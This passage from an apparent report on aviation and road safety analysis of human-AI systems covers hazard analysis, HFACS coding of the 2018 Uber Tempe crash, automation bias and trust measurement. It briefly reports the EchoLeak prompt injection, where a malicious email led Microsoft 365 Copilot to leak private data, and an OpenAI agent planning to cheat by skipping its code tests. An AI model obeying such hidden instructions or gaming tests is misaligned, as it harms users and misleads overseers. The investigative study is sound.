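Each cause needs a different remedy. The first needs a process for updating the database and a date beside each entry, and the second needs a data connection. For the third, developers could add training examples, or they could filter the model's output with an ordinary written rule that removes any runway below the required length, which an engineer can read and test. The rule wouldn't help with the first two causes, because even a correct rule gives wrong answers when its data are wrong.

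An analyst using SHELL would probably have found the outdated list on the display, because it is a mismatch between the crew and their equipment, but probably not the missing brake data, because that problem involves only machines.

The example also shows that a faster decision can leave the crew less informed. Crews that spend 12 minutes comparing airports learn something about each of them, including the ones they reject. If they instead accept COMBI's first suggestion after a minute, they may know much less about where they are going. COMBI can explain its choices, so the design team should test whether crews use the time they save to ask about them.

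### Kirwan's requirements and the HAIKU trials

STPA produces requirements for one design. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a general set of 165, which designers can use as a list of questions. The set covers eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, errors and failure management, competencies and training, and organisational readiness. (The article's subtotals add up to 167.) EASA's guidance shares 51 of the requirements. Sense-making is the largest area, with 44 requirements, and covers whether people can understand the situation and the AI system's part in it.

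Many of the questions apply to a particular link. For the operator, one question is whether the person can reject a task that the AI system assigns. For sensors, one is whether enough displays bypass the AI system for the person to check the true state of the aircraft. Another is whether people know which data the system ignored as outliers. The design team answers each question with yes, no, not applicable or "to be decided", and gives its reasons.

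Between December 2023 and January 2025, the design teams of FOCUS, COMBI and ISA went through the requirements, typically taking a full day for each prototype. The FOCUS review raised 27 issues. The team considered, for example, how to show whether FOCUS was on, and whether its highlights might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. For COMBI, the discussion of roles and sense-making was most useful. All three teams said the process was useful and straightforward.

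The teams could also draw on simulations. Five pilots tried FOCUS in the first round and 12 in the second. Twelve pilots tried COMBI, and an unstated number of controllers tried ISA. Some results led directly to changes. Pilots found FOCUS's red highlighting too strong and suggested adding a voice, and the team added one. Participants also noticed when a prototype was wrong, usually because of an error in its database. Kirwan reports that they did not over-trust the prototypes, but adds that they knew these were prototypes.

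These trials can prove very little about safety. They show that design teams can answer the questions and find things to improve, a useful result for a new checklist. But no team did a similar review without the checklist, so nobody knows how many of the 27 issues an experienced specialist would have raised anyway. The people who judged the process useful belonged to the same project as its author. Many questions about training and organisational readiness had no answer yet, because the prototypes were too far from service.

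The finding that participants noticed errors is weaker still. Unless the experimenters had planted a known number of errors, they couldn't tell how many had gone unnoticed. No one had taught the participants to recognise when the AI system was misbehaving, although such training is one of the requirements. A dozen pilots in a simulator are unlikely to meet the rare situations in which a learned model does worst, and Kirwan reports that none had come up so far.

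HAIKU ended on 31 August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, a European Commission project page. CORDIS's page of the same title lists a report on the project's second round of validation and another on testing its approach to safety, security and human factors. These reports may contain firmer results than the 2025 article could offer.

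### The two missing inputs

Kirwan says analysts can already use SHELL, STPA, HAZOP and similar methods on systems that combine people and AI, but that all these methods lack two inputs.

The first is a model of how the AI system fails. Analysts know some general types of failure, such as invented answers, biased data and situations at the edge of the training data, but they can't yet predict which are likely for a given kind of model, training data and job. In the COMBI example, this matters most in step 4. Anyone who knows about aircraft can see that a short runway would be dangerous, but explaining what would make COMBI propose one requires knowledge of the model.

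The second is a model of how people and AI fail together. The usual word for this is "complacency", which Kirwan considers a catch-all because nobody can predict from a design when it will occur. He asks how a regulator could certify a safety-critical system if the AI can fail and its users are likely to be complacent. He suggests simulations that last for months, because habits that form slowly won't appear in a trial of a few days.

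Two recent papers are relevant to the first input. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to a published scenario about keeping advanced AI systems under control, and notes that the companies developing such systems don't describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STAMP to organise factors that could lead to loss of control over AI systems. Both can suggest causes for an analyst to consider in step 4, but the analyst still needs to work out which are likely in a diversion aid trained on airport data.

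More has been written about the second input, mostly in extensions of STPA. In Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, an MIT doctoral thesis, the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions as well as unsafe single ones. Two actions that are each safe alone may be unsafe together, as when a pilot and an AI system both correct the same deviation and overshoot. Kopeikin applied the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Dos Reis and colleagues planned to build on his approach for their cockpit assistant.

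*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* starts instead from observations of multi-drone missions in a Norwegian defence programme. Observers recorded poor communication, confusion over roles, and operators and drones working towards different goals. These categories are more specific than "complacency", and an analyst could look for each of them in a control tower. But they come from one programme, and Kirwan wants to know when such failures are likely, which would require comparing many designs.

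In the meantime, organisations could collect some of the missing evidence from systems in service. Ziakkas and colleagues suggest tracking how often operators disagree with an AI system and how often they override it, to detect gradual changes before an accident. They did not test this proposal, and the figures would be hard to interpret. If crews overrode COMBI less each month, COMBI might be getting better or the crews might have stopped checking. An analyst would have to look at individual diversions to tell which.

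## Coding errors after an accident that involved an AI system

No hazard analysis finds everything, so investigators also have to learn from accidents. To compare accidents, they code each one by listing the factors that contributed to it and assigning each factor to a category in a fixed scheme. Most schemes for human error derive from the work of the British psychologist James Reason, who sorted errors by what the person had intended.

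### How investigators classify human error

Suppose a nurse has to give a patient an injection. Reaching for the right vial but picking up the one beside it is a slip, because the plan was right but the action went wrong. Forgetting the injection is a lapse, or failure of memory. Giving the planned drug when the patient needed a different one is a mistake, because the plan was wrong. Skipping a required barcode scan to save time is a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. The remedy depends on the type of error. Vials that look different may prevent the slip, but they won't help a nurse who has misunderstood what the patient needs.

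Reason also explained why a single error seldom causes an accident. Organisations have several layers of defence, such as design, training, supervision and alarms, which he compared to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors and violations by the people doing the work and usually have immediate effects. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor design, which may go unnoticed for years.

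Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned this account into a coding scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). The US Navy was its original user, according to SKYbrary's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024). The usual version has 19 categories at four levels:

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
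| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

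*Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, a review of 15 years of research, describes HFACS as one of the most widely adopted schemes for analysing the causes of accidents. In HFACS, slips and lapses are skill-based errors, and most mistakes are decision errors. Investigators typically start with the unsafe act closest to the accident, then ask at each further level what made it more likely.

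### How the same judgement gets two different codes

In HFACS, only people commit unsafe acts. If an air traffic controller puts a light aircraft too close behind a heavy jet, that is a decision error. If ISA, the runway-sequencing aid, makes the same choice and the controller doesn't veto it in time, the aid's choice is classified under "technological environment", a precondition that covers equipment, displays and automation. The unsafe act is then the controller's failure to object, although the aid made the bad judgement.

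HFACS has much finer categories for people's errors than for machines' errors. An analyst can record whether a person misperceived something, chose badly or broke a rule, but if a machine misidentifies an aircraft, predicts its path wrongly and then picks the wrong response, all three errors get the same code. Analysts don't have to blame the controller, though. HFACS was meant to get investigators to look beyond the front line, and a careful analyst can write as much as they like about the aid.

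This also affects statistics. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the country's 36,560 road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. A death caused by a driver misjudging a pedestrian belongs in that category. If an automated car makes the same misjudgement while a person is supposed to be watching it, the death may well be counted as human error too, because the person failed to intervene. The total alone wouldn't show that the machine had erred first.

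### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

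| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; system treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
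| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies it as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies it as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer around it; starts to suppress braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
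| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected the pedestrian early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path across the road. It treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle would. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the system to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

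Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), but if that wouldn't prevent the collision, it was designed not to brake hard merely to reduce the impact.

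The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

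The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact, but its data showed no such interaction.

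### Coding the driving system as equipment

An analyst who uses HFACS in the ordinary way starts with the operator. Watching a phone broke company policy, so it was a violation, but its type is debatable. A routine violation is a habit that management tolerates. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked the videos, so the habit may have been common. But Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so management did not fully tolerate it.

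The preconditions include complacency about the automation, which is an adverse mental state, and the technological environment, which covers everything the driving system did. At the supervisory level, the analyst records that managers seldom reviewed the videos and that Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car about five months before the accident. At the organisational level, Uber's group had no safety division or formal safety plan.

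Some factors have no obvious place because the people involved didn't work for Uber. These people include the pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the Arizona officials who exercised little oversight of testing. In a study of the VoePass flight 2283 accident in Brazil, Mendonca proposed a fifth level for a state's safety governance. This level was designed for aviation, but an analyst could use it to code Arizona's limited oversight.

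This coding mostly leads to recommendations about people: enforcing the phone ban, watching the videos, bringing back the second operator and setting up a safety department. The NTSB didn't use HFACS, but its emphasis was similar. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

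The NTSB doesn't always name the person first. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. In its 2020 report, the NTSB began the probable cause with Autopilot steering the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, then added the driver's distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. The Tempe crash had also involved a distracted person and a limited machine.

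### Coding it as an agent that can err

A scheme that allows machine errors records more of what went wrong inside the driving system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) drew on human factors methods to create one in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They designed it for AI agents, which carry out tasks by interacting with the world on their own, and mainly for agents built on language models, but parts of it suit other AI systems. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data, come from development. Contextual factors, such as unclear instructions, come from the situation. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action.

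Applied to Tempe, the scheme gives a different code to each stage:

- Observation: no clear failure. The radar detected the pedestrian at a moment when even an attentive driver, still coming out of a curve, might not have looked in her direction.
- Understanding: the system misclassified her and predicted her path wrongly.
- Decision-making: it planned to steer around an object that it took to be stationary, then withheld braking.
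- Action: no clear failure, since the car did what the system had planned.

This leads to recommendations about the software. Uber later made such changes. Its updated system kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the impact.

Separating the stages also helps to show which change would have mattered most. The old design withheld braking for a second and also limited how quickly braking could increase. Deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that without the one-second delay, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at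 30 to 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced this to a little over 20 mph. The car could have avoided her only if the system had recognised sooner that she was crossing. In Uber's simulation, the revised software did so 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision, although Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about.

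An analyst using this coding may stop at "the system misunderstood". But people designed the system to discard the earlier positions, and people decided when the car could brake. Ezell and colleagues address this risk by treating cognitive errors as the last step in a chain that begins with system and contextual factors. An analyst who leaves out the earlier steps would be blaming the machine as investigators used to blame the pilot.

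### Coding it by control loops

STAMP treats accidents as failures of control, so the analyst asks who or what could have stopped the car and why each didn't. The driving system withheld braking partly so that the operator could take over. The operator was looking at her phone and got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's emergency braking was off. Uber's supervisors had video of where the operator was looking and could have corrected her habits, but there is no evidence that they ever watched it. Arizona could have demanded a plan for keeping operators attentive, but didn't ask developers for one.

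Each of these safeguards depended on another that wasn't working. The obvious recommendations are to warn the operator as soon as an emergency begins, keep an independent braking system on, and check the operator's attention during the drive. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking on, put two people in each car, and added a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for approval and include a plan for managing inattention. The NTSB made six recommendations in total, none of them for a specific change to the software, much of which Uber had already changed.

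| Coding | Main finding | Main recommendations | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As equipment, in HFACS | The operator broke a rule and her managers didn't notice | Enforce the phone ban; supervise more; restore the second operator | Which part of the driving system went wrong |
| As an agent that can err | The system misunderstood what it had detected | Keep earlier positions; allow for people crossing anywhere; brake earlier | Who chose the design, and why nobody was watching |
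| By control loops | Each safeguard relied on another that wasn't working | Warn earlier; keep independent braking; monitor attention; require approval | How often similar errors occur in other accidents |

The control-loop coding is the most useful for preventing another crash like this one, because it covers the software and the people and shows how they depended on each other. An analyst who wants to count errors across hundreds of accidents still needs fixed categories. However, all three codings start from a finished report, so they can only rearrange what the NTSB had already found. A fair test would give the same raw evidence to separate teams, each using a different scheme, and compare what they looked for.

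### Whether a machine can make an error

Reason's error types depend on what the person intended. A slip and a mistake may look identical from outside, so the investigator tells them apart by finding out what the person was trying to do. Machines have no intentions in this sense, so an analyst who codes a machine error has to choose another standard. At least three standards are possible, and they lead to different codings of the Tempe crash.

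The strictest standard counts something as an error only if the system departed from its specification. By this standard, the driving system made no error when it suppressed braking, because its engineers had designed it to do that. It also reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. MCAS likewise met its specification when it lowered the nose on a false reading. This standard is easy to apply if the specification is written down, but it would not count a design fault as an error if the system was built as designed. It also works poorly for learned models, because nobody writes down the right output for every possible input.

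Under a broader standard, an error is a departure from the designer's intent. Uber's engineers presumably wanted the system to recognise pedestrians, so the misclassification was an error. But they also wanted to avoid unnecessary braking and were willing to leave emergencies to the operator, so the late braking was partly what they intended. Ezell and colleagues use a similar standard. They define a cognitive error as a flaw or breakdown that results in failure to perform the intended task, and they explicitly don't assume a human-like mind. An analyst still has to decide whose intention counts, since a user and a developer may want different things.

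The third standard is what a competent person would have done. An attentive driver would very likely have recognised a person with a bicycle and braked, so the system erred in both its classification and its response. Most people probably have this standard in mind when they say a self-driving car made a mistake. It is less suitable where machines and people have different abilities. The radar may have detected the pedestrian before a good driver would have, and it would be odd to praise the radar for that while calling the rest of the system incompetent.

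An analyst can use different standards for different purposes, but should record which standard supports each code. An engineer correcting a fault needs to know whether the program departed from its specification or the specification was wrong. Someone deciding whether the car should be on public roads will care more about how it compares with a competent driver.

Investigators can still draw something like the distinction between slips and mistakes, because many AI systems record their plans. The Tempe system's logs show that it carried out a wrong plan correctly, which resembles a mistake. If it had planned to brake and the brakes had failed, the error would have resembled a slip. A language model's written reasoning may provide similar evidence. In an evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Ezell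 and colleagues also warn that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its output, so an investigator should compare it with what the system did.

### Proposals for new categories

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan expects that the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and its European equivalent would need extra categories once AI systems enter service, both for the AI-related features of an event and for errors that arise when people and AI work together. For the Tempe crash, the first kind of category might cover the system's changing classifications, and the second might cover its reliance on an operator it hadn't alerted.

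Ezell and colleagues illustrate their own scheme with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in a malicious email could lead the assistant to reveal private information. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor. They couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden command from the user's request, or had distinguished them but followed the command anyway. The public advisories didn't include the logs that might have shown which.

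Missing logs may be a bigger obstacle than missing categories. Investigators could build the Tempe timeline because Uber gave them detailed data from the car. Without it, they might have accepted the operator's account of using the tablet. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete records of what an agent received and did, the exact version that was running, and the state of any tools it used. They noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, with longer periods in some cases. Investigators who started work two months after an accident could therefore find no records to code.

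Public incident databases have categories for coding causes, but these often go unused. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but most reports contained only basic details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists several schemes that the database hosts, including Goals, Methods, and Failures, which classifies technical causes, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts causes by entity, intentionality and timing. The Tempe crash would be awkward to code by entity, because a person and an AI system both failed within the same six seconds.

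Definitions of an AI incident also differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't. Aviation has learned a great deal from such near misses. Anyone comparing totals from two databases would first have to check whether both include them.

Broad categories can hide differences that matter for preventing accidents. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A scheme could code both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, although engineers would have to fix different problems.

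Other recent work uses AI to automate HFACS coding. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small language model to assign HFACS categories to aviation accidents. Plioutsias and Sarkar built a web-based tool that matches patterns in the wording of accident reports. Such tools could save investigators time, but they don't add a category for an AI system's own errors. A model trained on existing codes would also put every AI system under "technological environment".

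No published test appears to show that investigators using an AI-specific version of HFACS agree with one another or find more than they would with the ordinary version. EchoLeak is a single case, and even the scheme's designers coded it only tentatively.

### Checking whether coders agree

A coding scheme is of little use for comparing accidents if two people code the same accident differently. Plioutsias and Sarkar describe HFACS coding as mostly manual and "analyst-dependent". A new AI category with vague boundaries could make the results depend even more on the analyst. The usual check is to have two people code the same factors separately and calculate how much their agreement exceeds chance.

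In an invented example, two coders assign 50 factors to the four HFACS levels and agree on 35, or 70%. Some of that agreement means little, because both of them use one level much more than the others:

| Level | Coder A | Coder B | Agreements expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 10 | 10 | 10 × 10 / 50 = 2.0 |
| Preconditions | 30 | 28 | 30 × 28 / 50 = 16.8 |
| Supervision | 5 | 6 | 5 × 6 / 50 = 0.6 |
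| Organisation | 5 | 6 | 5 × 6 / 50 = 0.6 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20.0 |

If each coder had assigned the levels at random but kept the totals in the table, they would have agreed on about 20 factors, or 40%. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement they achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.50, the coders achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. This is "moderate" agreement under one common convention, but whether it is good enough depends on what the codes will be used for.

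The analyst should also find out where the coders disagreed. Suppose that 12 of the 50 factors concern the AI system, and the coders agreed on only three of those. They would then have agreed on 32 of the other 38, or 84%, but on 25% of the AI factors. The overall figure does not show that the scheme works fairly well for the other factors but poorly for the AI factors, where the investigators need it most.

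Coders often discuss their differences and settle on one answer. Mendonca had contributing factors coded independently and then classified by consensus. Consensus is sensible for a single accident, but anyone testing a scheme has to calculate kappa before the discussion, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement.

High agreement between coders doesn't show that the codes are right. If coders follow a manual that puts AI systems under "technological environment", they will agree almost perfectly without learning which part of the system failed. A better test of a new category would also measure whether the codes help engineers choose a remedy when the engineers don't know which scheme produced which codes.

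### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) discusses a double bind for operators, who may have to answer both for following an AI system's bad advice and for rejecting its good advice. Coding can make this worse. If a crew accepts the airport that COMBI recommends and a storm arrives there before they land, a coder could call this a decision error because the crew didn't check the weather. If a crew rejects COMBI's airport and runs into a storm at the one they preferred, a coder could also call that a decision error, or even a violation if the airline tells crews to follow COMBI unless they have a good reason not to.

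In both cases the coder knows how the flight ended, which the crew didn't know when they acted. One way to guard against hindsight is to ask whether another competent crew with the same training, information and time would probably have done the same. If so, the coder has little reason to code an unsafe act and should look instead at the advice, the display or the training. The answer depends on details that investigators can collect, such as what COMBI showed, how reliable it had been, and whether the crew had another source for the weather.

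Aviation has a similar principle for deciding whom to punish. EU law on reporting aviation occurrences defines a just culture as one where organisations don't punish people for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. AI systems make this principle harder to apply, because it isn't yet clear what training a pilot needs to recognise bad advice from them. A pilot without such training would have a strong case for protection under this definition.

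The Tempe operator would have had a weaker one, since she was watching a television show against company rules. She wasn't in the double bind either, because the driving system never advised her. The aftermath still shows how unevenly blame can fall. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB, which doesn't assign fault, had found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash.

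In the 2024 article *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, three experts used a 48-question safety culture questionnaire to consider how intelligent assistants might affect aviation. The article reports possible harms and ways AI could strengthen safety culture. These are informed judgements about systems that mostly don't exist yet, not the views of crews who have worked with them.

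Fear of blame could also deprive analysts of evidence. The US reporting system, which with a few exceptions protects pilots from prosecution for what they report, has been a steady source of information about problems in the cockpit. Crews who expect blame whether they follow an AI system or overrule it may not report wrong choices that didn't lead to an accident. Reports of those choices would be among the best evidence for choosing the new AI categories.

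## Measuring whether operators trust the AI system when they should

A crew's report that it followed bad advice shows that this can happen, but not how often crews follow bad advice or reject good advice. The easiest way to measure those rates is to ask operators whether they trust the AI system, but their opinion of it may differ from how they use its output.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

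Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 account of trust in automation. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) quotes their definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour in accepting, checking or rejecting the output. Trust is only one influence on reliance. Pilots who have little trust in COMBI, the diversion aid, may still take its first suggestion because they are short of fuel and have no time to compare airports.

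Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in each situation. Suppose COMBI is right nine times in ten, but most of its errors concern small airports with outdated data. A crew that trusts it equally everywhere can be right about its overall reliability and will still accept most of its mistakes. A crew with calibrated trust would trust COMBI less when a small airport appeared on the list.

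Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already sorted the ways people deal with automation in 1997:

- Use: the operator chooses to turn the automation on or off.
- Misuse: the operator relies on it too much.
- Disuse: the operator neglects it even though it would help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause this.
- Abuse: designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result.

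Researchers measuring operators can easily overlook abuse. If an airline stops supplying separate weather reports because COMBI already reads them, crews may appear to misuse COMBI when they simply have nothing to check it against.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also describes these two kinds of error. Complacency is a closely related term for relying on automation without watching it enough. In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises.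 On this account, complacency looks less like laziness, because someone who rechecks a system that is nearly always right will usually find nothing and neglect something else in the meantime.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes China Airlines flight 006, a 747 that plunged 30,000 feet in 1985 after an engine failure, in part because the crew relied on the autopilot. Later experiments found the same tendency in medicine. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, asked 50 general practitioners to assess skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of them correctly disagreed when the tool was wrong.

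Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy also fell, but by less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

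### When the system seems like a colleague

Lee and See thought people base their trust in a system on how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers made it for. The designers' purpose rarely matters to someone using a lever, but people consider something similar, a colleague's motives, when deciding whether to trust that colleague. A captain who asks a first officer whether to divert considers the first officer's competence, and perhaps also whether he or she just wants to get home.

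Operators who treat an AI system as a colleague may judge it in the same way, whether it is really a tool or a teammate. The system has no intentions, but the people who built and bought it do. If an airline set COMBI to prefer airports where rebooking passengers is cheap, crews would have a good reason to trust its list less, even if every airport on it were safe. A friendly tone is not evidence that the system is competent or serves a good purpose.

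Fluent language may also raise trust without any gain in reliability. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models advise on many subjects in one consistent voice, so someone who knows how to check one answer may be unable to check the next. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

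Experiments on the source of advice give mixed results. Gaube and colleagues showed clinicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. Madhavan and Wiegmann, however, found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts for the same error rate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites both results and treats the question as unsettled. An analyst therefore can't assume that operators will trust a system more, or less, because it resembles a person.

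### What a questionnaire can measure

The usual measure of trust is a questionnaire on which people rate statements about a system. It is cheap, and researchers can use it before the system exists. In 2023, Miller and colleagues put 33 statements about AI to people in US aviation through an open online survey. By mid-July they had 273 responses, 42 of them from people who identified themselves as pilots. These preliminary figures are for the pilots:

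| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provides reliable results | 69.0% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| I have confidence in the accuracy of AI applications | 59.5% | 14.3% | 26.2% |
| AI applications are trustworthy | 64.3% | 26.2% | 35.7% |
| I trust AI to avoid mistakes without intervention | 35.7% | 11.9% | 52.4% |
| I am comfortable relying on AI for important decisions | 31.0% | 4.8% | 64.2% |
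| I trust AI to make decisions in my best interest | 23.8% | 31.0% | 45.2% |

Miller and colleagues concluded that pilots trust AI overall but are markedly more negative when it affects them personally. The figures suggest such a gap. Of the 42 pilots, 29 thought AI reliable and only 13 were comfortable relying on it for important decisions, so at least 16 thought it reliable but were not comfortable relying on it for those decisions. The statement about the pilot's best interest, which is the closest to a question about intentions, had the least agreement.

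The row on trustworthiness adds up to 126%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. The row on whether advertising increases trust adds up to 96% and lists 0.5% as neutral, although one of the 42 pilots would be 2.4%. The respondents were self-selected and few, so the survey would be a weak guide to pilots' opinions even without these errors. It also didn't distinguish private pilots from airline pilots, or ask about any particular system on the flight deck.

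A larger and cleaner survey would still not measure calibration, because the analyst needs to know how reliable the system is, and "AI" in general has no single reliability. A pilot who agrees that AI is reliable might be thinking of a ground proximity warning or of a chatbot. The answers also can't show what the pilot would do if the system made a wrong suggestion at night when fuel was low. Questionnaires are more useful when they cover one system in a case the person has just worked through, and when researchers compare the answers with what the person did.

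### Acceptance and joint accuracy

To measure reliance, researchers need cases with known answers. They can then work out how often people accept the system's advice when it is correct and when it is wrong, and how accurate the person and the system are together. Low acceptance of correct advice indicates under-reliance, and high acceptance of wrong advice indicates over-reliance.

In an invented example, an airline tests an AI system that identifies the fault behind a cockpit warning. Over 200 simulated cases, the system is right in 160 and wrong in 40:

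| | AI right (160 cases) | AI wrong (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept | 152, all correct | 30, all wrong |
| Operators reject | 8, all wrong | 10, of which they correct 8 |

The operators accept 152 / 160 = 95% of the correct answers, but also 30 / 40 = 75% of the wrong ones. Their joint accuracy with the AI system is (152 + 8) / 200 = 80%, the same as the system's accuracy alone, because they correct eight of its errors and change eight of its right answers to wrong ones.

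The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether operators trust the system when they should. The operators agreed with the system in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%, which a manager might take as a sign of well-placed trust. Suppose that after a change to the display they accept only 10 of the wrong answers and still correct 80% of those they reject. Joint accuracy rises to (152 + 24) / 200 = 88%, while agreement falls to 81%. Override counts from daily service have the same weakness.

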